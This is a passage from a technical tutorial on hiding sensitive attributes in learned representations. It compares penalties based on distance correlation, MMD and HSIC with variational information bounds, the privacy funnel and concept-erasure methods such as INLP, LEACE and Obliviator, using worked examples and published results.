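4. Normalise. Repeating step 3 with the S table against itself gives 40/81, and with the Z table against itself 16/81. Dividing 8/81 by the square root of their product gives 0.316.

The distance correlation is the square root of that, 0.56, where ordinary correlation is zero.

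Székely and colleagues prove that, if the two variables have finite average size, their population distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if they are independent. The proof uses characteristic functions, which describe a variable's whole distribution in terms of frequencies. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones. The squared distance covariance is the squared gap between the joint function and that product, added up over all frequencies with a positive weight on each, so it is zero only when the two are equal.

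Distance correlation is normalised, so multiplying every number in Z by a constant doesn't change it. An encoder can lower a covariance penalty by making all its numbers smaller, but this hides nothing because an attacker can scale them back up. NoPeek, a defence for split inference, uses the distance correlation between Z and the input X rather than between Z and S.

### Comparing two groups with maximum mean discrepancy

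When S is a yes/no attribute, hiding it means giving Z the same distribution in both groups. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far apart two distributions are. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two points. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / γ²)

where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the points and γ, the width, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical points score 1 and distant ones score nearly 0. The squared MMD is then

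MMD² = (average similarity within group 0) + (average similarity within group 1) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

If the groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. In the example where one group always has Z = 0 and the other has −1 or 1, a width of 1 gives 1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77, even though the covariance is zero.

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of MMD that explains its name. MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' averages over all functions of Z that are smooth enough, in a sense set by the kernel. The function that achieves this maximum is still a kind of adversary, but it comes from a restricted family, and the kernel formula gives its score directly, with no training.

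### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

Many attributes have more than two values, and some, like age or income, are continuous. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure that handles all of these.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain HSIC as an extension of covariance. One looks for smooth functions f of Z and g of S whose covariance is as large as possible, rather than taking the covariance of Z and S themselves. In the three-value example, f(Z) = Z and g(S) = S² would reveal the relation. Several such pairs may exist, each capturing a different way in which Z and S are related, and HSIC is the sum of their squared covariances.

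In practice, nobody has to find the functions. For a batch of n examples, the usual estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

- K is an n × n table of similarities between representations, with k(z_i, z_j) in row i and column j.
- L is the same kind of table for the sensitive attribute, with entries l(s_i, s_j) from a second kernel l.
- H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the centring matrix. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 11ᵀ is a table filled with ones. Multiplying by H on both sides does the double-centring from step 2 of distance correlation.
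- The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables.

HSIC is computed in almost the same way as distance covariance, but with similarities in place of distances. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that the distance-based and kernel-based families are equivalent, given the right choice of kernel.

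For a yes/no attribute coded as 0 and 1, with l(s, s′) = ss′, HSIC is MMD² multiplied by p²(1 − p)², where p is the share of people with S = 1. This factor is 0.0625 for a balanced attribute and 0.0023 for a 95/5 split. With the same λ, the penalty on the unbalanced attribute is therefore about 28 times weaker, which is easy to overlook when reusing λ on another dataset.

### When zero means independence

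HSIC = 0 proves independence when both kernels are characteristic, meaning that each kernel's MMD is zero only for identical distributions. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), the Gaussian and Matérn kernels are characteristic, while the linear kernel zz′ is not. With two linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance and equals 0 for Z = S², even though Z depends on S. With two Gaussian kernels of width 1, HSIC is 0.048 for the same example.

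Early results required the product of the two kernels to be characteristic for pairs (Z, S). *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) showed that each kernel only needs to be characteristic on its own variable, which is much easier to check. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) extends this to practically any data that has a probability distribution.

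These theorems apply to the exact population value of HSIC. Training uses only an estimate from a batch, and the difference between the two can cause several problems.

### Kernel width, batch size and bias

Kernel width matters a lot, even though every Gaussian kernel is characteristic. In the three-value example, widening both kernels from 1 to 10 cuts HSIC from 0.048 to 0.0000003. A representation that copied S would have an HSIC of 0.00017 at that width, almost 600 times more. With very wide kernels, HSIC in effect reduces to covariance, so the penalty acts almost entirely on linear relations. Székely and colleagues noticed in 2007 that a large class of weightings of the characteristic functions has this problem, giving ordinary squared correlation when the data are small relative to the scale of the weighting. They chose their own weighting to avoid it.

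A very narrow kernel fails because the gradient vanishes. The similarity between almost any two people is close to 0 and barely changes when the encoder moves their representations.

A common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets the width to the median distance between pairs of examples. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes it as a standard choice. The heuristic also keeps the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking Z, since the width shrinks too. The theory behind it was limited for a long time. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) proves that estimates of HSIC converge to the true value for fixed kernels, but reports no known result of this kind for kernels fitted to the data, as they are under the median heuristic.

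Batch size is also a compromise. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) reports that the time needed to compute HSIC is proportional to the square of the sample size. A batch of 256 needs about 65,000 similarities per table, which takes very little computation compared with running a neural network. A dataset of 45,000 people would need about two billion, so the penalty has to be computed on batches, but a batch of 64 may contain only three people with a rare value of S.

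Small batches also bias the estimate upwards, because the trace formula and the simplest estimate of MMD both count each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. Suppose two groups of 32 have exactly the same distribution of Z, and two different people have an average similarity of 0.5. The estimate of MMD² then averages (2/32) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.031, even though the true value is zero. An encoder can reduce this spurious penalty by making everyone's Z more alike, which loses task information without hiding anything. Leaving out the self-comparisons, as *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes, gives an unbiased estimate that is sometimes negative. The same paper is about a harder problem. Kernel and distance tests get worse at detecting dependence as the number of dimensions grows, and representations often have hundreds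 of dimensions.

Finally, a penalty can be tiny even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose an encoder treats both groups identically, except that it gives 1% of the people with S = 1 a Z that nobody else has. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is at most 0.0002, far below the bias in the previous example, yet an attacker can identify S for each of those people with certainty. Akbari and colleagues raise a related concern about using HSIC to keep task information. Because HSIC adds every relation into a single number, an optimiser tends to preserve the stronger relations at the expense of the weaker ones. For the same reason, a penalty on S concentrates on removing the strong relations and may leave weak ones in place.

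### An example with bank transactions

*Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026) used an HSIC penalty on representations of bank customers. The encoder reads a customer's transactions in order and learns to give similar representations to different stretches of the same customer's history. A separate model uses the representation to predict whether the customer will leave the bank. The dataset has 13 million transactions from 96,000 customers.

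They first measured how well the representation predicts various summary features, such as how much a customer spends at each type of shop, using R², the share of a feature's variation that a predictor explains. They then retrained the encoder with λ × HSIC(Z, S) added to its loss, where S was one group of features. Hiding the features based on shop types lowered their R² by 17.9 percentage points, and hiding those based on transaction amounts lowered theirs by 22.2 points. The R² of other features changed little.

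The penalty lowered ROC-AUC by about 1–2% from 0.738. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random customer who leaves above a random one who stays, so guessing would score 0.5.

That is a small loss of accuracy, but the penalty probably removed only part of the information. On another bank's data, the same type of encoder had an R² of 0.82 for shop types and 0.45 for amounts. If the values before the penalty were similar here, an attacker could still explain more than half of the variation in shop types and about a fifth of the variation in amounts. The experiment shows that an HSIC penalty can selectively weaken a chosen group of features, but it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by removing them completely.

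### Penalising mutual information

Mutual information, I(Z;S), detects every kind of dependence without any choice of kernel, but it is hard to estimate. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found a way to minimise it anyway, by minimising something that is never smaller. Their full objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X) − λI(Z;S)

The last term hides the sensitive attribute. The middle term, with its own weight β, penalises any information Z carries about the input. Without the last term, the objective is the information bottleneck, an older method that keeps what is useful for predicting Y and discards the rest.

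The derivation starts from the fact that the encoder sees only X. Once X is known, S adds nothing to what one can predict about Z, so

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S)

The last entropy is the uncertainty about the input for someone who knows both Z and S. To bound it, Moyer and colleagues train a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and S. Any decoder's average loss, −E[log p(x|z,s)], is at least as large as that entropy, which gives

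I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) − E[log p(x|z,s)]

Suppose an input X consists of two independent, evenly split bits, one for smiling and one for race (S). If Z copies both, I(Z;X) is 2 bits, H(X|S) is 1 and a perfect decoder's loss is 0, so the bound is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit, which is the true leakage. If Z copies only the smile bit, the bound is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A poor decoder with a loss of 0.3 bits would raise it to 0.3, which overstates the leakage. Decoder errors can only raise the bound, so they never cause it to understate the leakage.

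The example also shows why the penalty removes S in particular. The decoder gets S for free, so Z doesn't need to carry it for the reconstruction to succeed. Carrying it still costs something under the compression term, so the encoder does best to drop it. After substituting the bound, the objective becomes

maximise E[log p(y|z)] − (β + λ)I(Z;X) + λE[log p(x|z,s)]

All three networks (encoder, task head and decoder) are now trained toward the same objective, with no adversary. The encoder adds Gaussian noise to its output, and Moyer and colleagues approximate I(Z;X) by comparing the noisy outputs for every pair of inputs in the batch. The decoder needs S only during training, so a phone can run the finished encoder without being given its owner's race.

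The term H(X|S) in the bound is a constant, so training can ignore it, but nobody knows its value for real photos. One can therefore lower the bound without learning how many bits still leak.

Moyer and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting income while hiding gender, and trained a fresh attacker with three layers on each finished representation:

| Method | Task accuracy | Fresh attacker's accuracy |
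|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common value | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Autoencoder with an MMD penalty | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial training | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Variational upper bound | 84.2% | 77.6% |

The attacker gained 0.20 bits with the upper bound, compared with 0.40 under adversarial training, and task accuracy was no lower. But the attacker's accuracy of 77.6% was still ten points above the baseline guess. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, no method predicted creditworthiness more than 2.5 points better than always naming the most common value, so those results provide little evidence about which method is better. Moyer and colleagues also could not reproduce the low leakage originally reported for the adversarial method, and acknowledge that they may have built a stronger attacker.

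### Why a low lower bound proves nothing

Adversarial training penalises mutual information too, but through a bound in the other direction. Since the adversary's loss L_S is never lower than H(S|Z),

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − L_S

If the right-hand side is 0.5 bits, Z leaks at least 0.5 bits about S. If it is close to zero, the bound is uninformative, because leakage is never negative. In the earlier example where S depends on whether two ±1 numbers match, logistic regression gives a lower bound of exactly 0, although Z reveals S completely.

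Moyer and colleagues blame weak or poorly trained adversaries for some failures of adversarial training. In their experiments, the adversary that trained alongside the encoder predicted S badly, while a new one predicted it easily.

A penalty derived from information theory can still depend on how good a classifier is. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) starts from a penalty on I(Z;S), approximates it with a lower bound, and ends up training the encoder against an ordinary adversarial classifier. In *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) also train the encoder against a classifier, but use an estimator called CLUB, which they present as an upper bound. It is an upper bound only when the classifier is good. CLUB compares the log-probability that the classifier gives to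 each person's true attribute with the log-probability it gives to attributes drawn at random. If the classifier gives the same answer for every Z, the two are equal and the estimate is zero, whatever Z contains.

*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) reviews results showing that the variance of other popular neural estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information, and that some violate basic rules, such as the rule that processing data cannot add information to it.

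### The privacy funnel

All the objectives so far assume that the designer knows the task. Sometimes a person wants to release data for uses that nobody has specified yet. The privacy funnel covers this case by keeping as much information about the whole input as possible:

maximise I(X;Z) subject to I(S;Z) ≤ r

where r is the number of bits about S that the person is willing to leak. An equivalent version fixes the amount of useful information and minimises the leakage. As r varies, the solutions trace out a trade-off curve.

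In one extreme case, a person can release something useful and leak nothing sensitive. Suppose people choose among three film genres, with shares of 50%, 25% and 25% in one political group and 25%, 50% and 25% in the other. Revealing only whether someone chose the third genre conveys 0.81 bits about their choice but leaks nothing about their politics, because that genre is equally popular in both groups. This would be impossible with only two genres if the groups' shares differed, since any signal that depended on the choice would also be more common in one group.

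*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general condition for releasing useful information with zero leakage. It splits the dependence between S and X into components, each the squared correlation between a function of S and a function of X. When X has no more possible values than S, such a release is possible if and only if the smallest component is zero.

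A zero component means that some non-constant function of the data, g(x), has the same average for every value of S. If we shift g so that this average is zero, we can release a coin flip that comes up heads with probability ½ + c·g(x), for a small constant c. Among people with any given value of S, the coin comes up heads exactly half the time, so it reveals nothing about S even though it depends on x. Such a function always exists when X has more possible values than S. This includes photographs in principle, but finding the function requires knowing the exact joint distribution of photos and attributes.

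### The deep variational privacy funnel on faces

In *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024) apply the funnel to face recognition with neural networks. They keep an existing face recogniser fixed and use the 512 numbers it computes for each photo as the input X. A new encoder turns X into Z, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct X from Z. A penalty with weight α, which plays the role of λ, limits how much information Z contains about gender or race.

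They build two versions. One measures leakage with a classifier that predicts S, and the other uses the same kind of upper bound as Moyer and colleagues, with a decoder that receives both Z and S. The second also gives some protection to attributes that the designer never thought of, because it compresses Z, and I(S;Z) can never exceed I(X;Z) for any attribute S.

Both versions require more than adding a formula to the loss, because several terms in the objective have no closed form. Razeghi and colleagues estimate these terms with discriminators, networks that learn to tell samples of two distributions apart. Each round of training has six steps, some of them adversarial, so the method still needs much of the adversarial setup that penalties were supposed to replace.

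Utility was the true match rate, the share of photo pairs of the same person that the system accepts when it also wrongly accepts 10% of pairs of different people, which is a lenient setting for a face recogniser. Leakage was the accuracy of a support vector classifier, a standard attacker, trained on Z. The table gives match rate / attacker's accuracy, in per cent, for the classifier version with one recogniser (trained with the ArcFace loss) and 512 numbers in Z. Morph and FairFace are collections of face photos.

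| Hidden attribute | No penalty module | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace | 99.6 / 92.7 | 93.8 / 91.7 | 84.0 / 85.9 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| Gender, Morph | 99.6 / 99.6 | 95.6 / 99.1 | 83.4 / 97.0 | 60.5 / 84.6 |
| Race, Morph | 99.6 / 99.3 | 95.6 / 99.7 | 83.3 / 99.7 | 60.1 / 99.7 |

On Morph at α = 10, the attacker identified gender correctly 84.6% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the more common value. Gender has an entropy of only 0.62 bits in that dataset, meaning that about 85% of the photos share one value. On FairFace, where gender is balanced, the attacker's accuracy was 60.5%, about 10 points above chance. In both cases, reaching this level of protection lowered the match rate by nearly 40 points.

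The most striking result is for race on Morph, where the penalty ruined the recogniser and left race as easy to predict as before. Razeghi and colleagues' estimate of the leakage nevertheless fell slightly, from 0.57 bits to 0.55, and both figures are far too low. By Fano's inequality, an attacker who is right 99.7% of the time has at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty left about an attribute with four values. Race has an entropy of about 0.92 bits in Morph, so Z must leak at least 0.89 bits. Anyone who relied on the estimate instead of running an attack would have concluded that the penalty had hidden almost half the information. The penalty did have some effect when Z had 256 numbers, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 87% at α = 10.

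One possible cause appears in the published equations. In the first training step, both the encoder and the classifier that predicts S learn to give the true attribute a lower probability, whereas a proper adversary would learn to raise it. A classifier trained this way can satisfy the penalty by predicting S wrongly, even if Z still reveals just as much about S. This may be a misprint that isn't in the software.

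The upper-bound version gave a worse trade-off on gender in FairFace, even though its bound is safer in theory. At α = 1, it matched 74% of faces and the attacker predicted gender with 87% accuracy, while the classifier version matched 84% and the attacker reached 86%. Compressing everything about a face probably also removes what identifies the person.

### Penalties compared with adversaries

The methods differ in what they add to training and in how they fail:

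| Method | Extra work | Typical problem in training | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training adversary | A second network, with one or more steps per round | Cycling, vanishing gradients, the inversion trap | Anything the adversary is too weak or too slow to find |
| Covariance | Almost none | Shrinking Z lowers the penalty | Every purely nonlinear relation |
| Distance correlation, MMD, HSIC | Comparing all pairs in a batch | Noisy small batches; for MMD and HSIC, a badly chosen width | Weak or rare relations, especially in many dimensions |
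| Variational upper bound | A decoder that reconstructs X | Compression removes task information | How much still leaks, since the constant is unknown |

Encoders are easier to train with penalties. The encoder and the models trained alongside it minimise a single loss, so the usual tools for training neural networks apply. If the encoder is simple enough, minimising a loss with a kernel penalty has a closed-form solution. The advantage is limited, because the loss still has many local minima when the encoder is a deep network.

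The one real strength of adversaries is that they can learn which parts of Z reveal S. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity by distance across all the numbers in Z, so if S is encoded in only two of 512 numbers, the other 510 can mask it. A classifier can learn to ignore those 510. Moyer and colleagues grant that an adversary at its optimum would do as well as their bound, and that adversaries are sometimes easier to train.

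The choice of method made little difference in a direct comparison. In *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) used images of handwritten digits rotated to one of five angles. The task was to recognise the digit and hide the angle, which an attacker could guess 20% of the time by chance. Accuracy on the angle was 38.9% after training with an MMD penalty, 38.4% with an adversary and 38.2% with the variational upper bound. Accuracy on the digit was between 95% and 96% for all three.

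Their own method reached 20.0% on the angle and 98.1% on the digit without labels for the angle. It splits the representation into a part that predicts the digit and a part that holds everything else, requires the two together to reconstruct the image, and uses HSIC to keep them independent. Replacing HSIC with a limit on the information in each part worked equally well, so the split seems to account for most of the result. The approach suits an attribute like rotation, which is unrelated to the digit written. If S helps to predict Y, as gender helps to predict income in the census data, a method without labels for S has no basis for leaving that information out.

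## Can an attribute be removed after a model has been trained?

The methods described so far change how an encoder is trained. This is often impossible, because the encoder belongs to another company or is too large to retrain for every attribute someone might want to hide. Erasure adds a small function that edits the encoder's representations without changing the encoder itself. A phone could run a downloaded encoder, apply the eraser and send only the edited representations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share representations of medical images instead of the images themselves. A hospital fits the eraser once, on patients whose sensitive attribute it knows, and can then apply it to patients whose attribute it doesn't know.

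Many erasers do not use the task label Y either. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a company that distributes representations to customers who use them for different tasks. The aim is then, as in the privacy funnel, to remove S and keep as much of everything else as possible.

### Removing one direction at a time

A linear classifier predicts S from a weighted sum of the numbers in Z. If w is its list of weights, it uses only the part of Z that lies along the direction w. Deleting that part makes the classifier useless:

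Z ← Z − (w·Z / ‖w‖²) w

A second linear classifier may still predict S from another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore train a new classifier on the edited representations, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats the baseline guess. They call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a yes/no attribute, each round removes one dimension.

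One test of INLP used word vectors, which represent single words as lists of numbers, and tried to hide whether a word leaned male or female. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting this fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Another experiment used nearly 400,000 short biographies. The task was to identify each person's profession from 28 options while hiding their gender. BERT, an early language model, produced the representations, each consisting of 768 numbers. After up to 300 rounds of removal, profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

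A small example shows how INLP can remove too much. Let u be +1 for people who are smiling and −1 for others, and let s be +1 or −1 depending on race, with the two unrelated. Suppose Z consists of the numbers u + s and u. Their difference is s, so the first classifier uses that difference to predict race. Deleting its direction replaces both numbers with their average, u + s/2, which still depends on race. The second round deletes the average as well, which leaves two zeros and removes the information about smiling along with the information about race.

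### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that a linear eraser must give every group the same average representation. This condition is both necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average Z. If all groups have the same average Z, they therefore have the same average score. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score, so always guessing that shared score does at least as well as the classifier.

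*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) equalises the two group averages in a single step by deleting only the direction between them. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the representation less.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, goes further. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, it is the one with the smallest mean squared change to Z. Belrose and colleagues give the solution in matrix form. For a yes/no attribute it simplifies to

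r(Z) = Z − c × ŝ(Z) / Var(ŝ)

Here ŝ(Z) is the ordinary linear regression prediction of S from Z, minus its mean; Var(ŝ) is the variance of that prediction; and c lists the covariance of each number in Z with S. LEACE predicts S and subtracts from each number in Z the part that varies with the prediction.

In the smile example, regression recovers s perfectly by taking the difference between the two numbers. Only the first number is correlated with race, so c = (1, 0) and LEACE subtracts s from that number alone. The result is (u, u), which contains all the information about the smile but none about race. Deleting the first number would also equalise the averages, but it would double the mean squared change from 1 to 2.

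On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance and lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased information about which of 18 parts of speech a word belonged to. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left enough information for a classifier to beat the baseline guess.

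The guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, the group averages will differ slightly. He and colleagues show that the squared difference, suitably scaled, grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so a hospital with few patients and representations with many dimensions gets weaker protection.

### Why nonlinear attackers still succeed

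Suppose the smile example had a third number, equally likely to be +3 or −3 for people with s = +1, and equally likely to be +1 or −1 for people with s = −1. Its average is zero in both groups, so LEACE does not change it. An attacker can still recover everyone's race by squaring it, which gives 9 when s = +1 and 1 when s = −1.

Even a simple threshold, guessing s = +1 whenever the third number is above 2, is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. Logistic regression trained on these numbers would learn a constant guess and miss the leak.

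An obvious remedy is to let the eraser use squares too. Kernels offer a systematic way to do this, because they compare two points using many features computed from each, such as squares and products. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) removed gender linearly from such features and then trained a network to produce ordinary word vectors whose features would match the edited ones.

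Erasure protected gender only against an attacker that used the same kernel and settings. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, such an attacker predicted gender with 59% accuracy on average, while one that used a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted gender with 97% accuracy, whichever kernel was used for erasure.

An example with a kernel based on squares shows why. Suppose a number is always +1 or −1 in one group, while in the other it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise +2 or −2, with both signs equally likely in each group. The average is 0 and the average square is 1 in both groups, so the eraser has nothing to remove. But an attacker can still tell the groups apart by checking whether the number's absolute value is 1.

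Even with a Gaussian kernel, erasure doesn't guarantee that the attribute is gone. Two groups with the same average Gaussian features must have the same distribution, but only when those features come from actual representations. After the eraser deletes a direction, the edited features generally don't match any actual representation, so the groups can still differ even if their averages are equal. Akbari and colleagues point out that an attacker can apply a further nonlinear function to the edited features.

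Another family of erasers uses rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to describe data to a given precision. These methods, such as KRaM from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), spread out the representations of people who share a value of S, so that sharing it no longer makes their representations similar. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) objects that the functions these methods learn start out invertible and become only nearly non-invertible during training. This is a serious problem for privacy because anyone who can undo the edit can recover S.

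### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues built an eraser called Obliviator, which is designed to make the representation Z independent of the sensitive attribute S, so that no attacker can recover S from Z. It alternates between training a small neural network and solving an eigenvalue problem. Let Z_0 be the original representation, Z_i the representation at the start of round i, and Z the network's output.

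In the first step, the network learns to minimise

HSIC(Z, S) − τ_Y HSIC(Z, Y) − τ_0 HSIC(Z, Z_0) − τ_i HSIC(Z, Z_i)

where HSIC is the kernel measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations. The first term hides the attribute. The others reward the network for keeping Z related to the task label, the original representation and the input to the current round. On the biographies, the three weights are 4, 0.02 and 0.05. Without task labels, the Y term disappears and the other two weights rise to 0.05 and 0.1.

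The last two terms are useful even with task labels, because training with HSIC tends to lose weak relations. If a feature is only weakly related to profession but prominent in the original representation, those terms help to preserve it.

The second step finds functions of Z that vary as closely as possible with Y, Z_0 and Z_i but have zero covariance with S. This is an eigenvalue problem, so standard software can solve it without gradient training. The eigenvectors give the functions, and the eigenvalues measure how much useful information each function carries. Obliviator keeps the functions whose eigenvalues are above a small fraction of the largest (1/10,000 for the biographies) and uses their values as the representation for the next round.

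Each function kept has the same average for men and women. A nonlinear combination of them may still reveal gender, as in kernel erasure, so the next round trains a new network to remove what remains. The eigenvalue step makes this easier by making the task information more explicit.

When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss without the alternation, using either one hidden layer or four, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated without reaching chance.

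They also approximate the kernels with a few thousand random features, which makes it practical to compute HSIC on the whole training set instead of on small batches.

### How well Obliviator hides gender and race

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two collections of tweets. The race labels for the tweets are based on dialect, African-American or Standard American English. The last two columns show how many percentage points above the baseline guess an attacker still scored after the best earlier method. "Fine-tuned" means BERT was trained further on the task, and "frozen" means it was not.

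| Dataset | Task | Hidden attribute | Baseline guess | Best earlier method, fine-tuned, with task labels | Best earlier method, frozen, no task labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Profession, out of 28 | Gender | 54% | 14 | 8 |
| Dial-Sentiment | Happy or sad | Race | 63% | 13 | 9 |
| Dial-Mention | Mentions another user or not | Race | 50% | 12 | 12 |

Obliviator reduced the attacker's accuracy to close to that of the baseline guess in all six cases. With fine-tuned BERT and task labels, it did so on both tweet datasets with very little loss of task accuracy. On the biographies, profession accuracy was still about 85% when gender accuracy had fallen to about 60%.

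The last few percentage points of accuracy in predicting the attribute are the hardest to remove. For fine-tuned BERT with task labels, erasing gender from the biographies took about 98 minutes on one graphics card, and about 95% of that time was spent lowering the accuracy of gender prediction from 63% to chance.

Akbari and colleagues tested the erased representations fairly rigorously. They trained ten new attackers, three neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs) with different settings, and reported the result of the most accurate one. An earlier trial shows why it was wise to use both kinds of attacker. After erasure by a single large network, the neural attackers did no better than chance, while an SVM predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. The neural attackers matched the SVM once the eigenvalue step had compressed the representation. The gender information had therefore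 still been present before compression, but the neural attackers had been too hard to train to find it.

Good results against ten attackers do not prove that no attacker can recover S. Obliviator's training can stop at a poor solution, and Akbari and colleagues say that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can stop every nonlinear attacker while preserving the rest of the data. In the worst case, a representation could contain S in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find what to remove.

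Task labels can help a great deal in preserving accuracy, depending on the task. On Dial-Mention with frozen BERT, Obliviator kept nearly all the task accuracy with labels and lost noticeably more without them. Fine-tuning BERT on the task beforehand made up for much of the difference. Labels mattered less for biographies when the model was frozen. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the 28 professions shape the representation so strongly that preserving its general structure also preserves much of the information about profession, while a single yes/no label has a weaker effect on that structure.

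### Does the cost come from the model or from the world?

Akbari and colleagues also erased gender from biographies represented by GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-2 did about as well as BERT. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy stayed higher with Llama and DeepSeek, and with DeepSeek it fell only slightly when Obliviator could use task labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects dependencies a particular model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

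There is something to this. In the smile example, the first number mixes smile and race although the two are unrelated, and a better encoder would keep them apart. Still, a trade-off curve measures the eraser as well as the model. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, applied a different eraser to the same four kinds of representation. They train an encoder and a decoder to minimise

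reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(Z, S)

As in the method of Moyer and colleagues, the decoder receives both S and Z. No profession labels are used. The table compares profession accuracy at roughly equal gender accuracy. Obliviator has a range because it was run both with and without task labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
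|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

On BERT, the new eraser kept 13 points more than Obliviator did with task labels. The model and the biographies were the same, so at least 13 points of Obliviator's loss came from the method. The advantage of stronger models also seems smaller with the better eraser. DeepSeek's lead over BERT was two points, compared with nine at the top of Obliviator's range.

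When Y and S are related in the data, even a better model or a better eraser cannot eliminate the loss of accuracy. Experiments on the sentiment of tweets show this most clearly, because the researchers controlled how sentiment and dialect were related. In an 80% split, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy before and after erasure. The Obliviator results are from runs without task labels, measured when race accuracy had fallen to 55%.

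| Split | Before INLP | After INLP | Before Obliviator | After Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowers accuracy by one point when race and sentiment are unrelated and by around 15 points when they are strongly related. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed sampling, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. That is a good explanation if the wider population is balanced, in which case a more representative sample would help, but no sample will help if the population itself is skewed. For example, if 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy, a classifier using a representation that hides the group must predict "happy" equally often for both, which limits its accuracy to 70% even with a perfect language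 model.

He and colleagues can predict much of LEACE's accuracy loss before erasing anything. Let β be the share of people with Y = 1 in the first group minus the share in the second. If β is positive, a good classifier should give the first group higher scores on average. LEACE makes the two averages equal, which in effect lowers everyone's score in the first group relative to the second.

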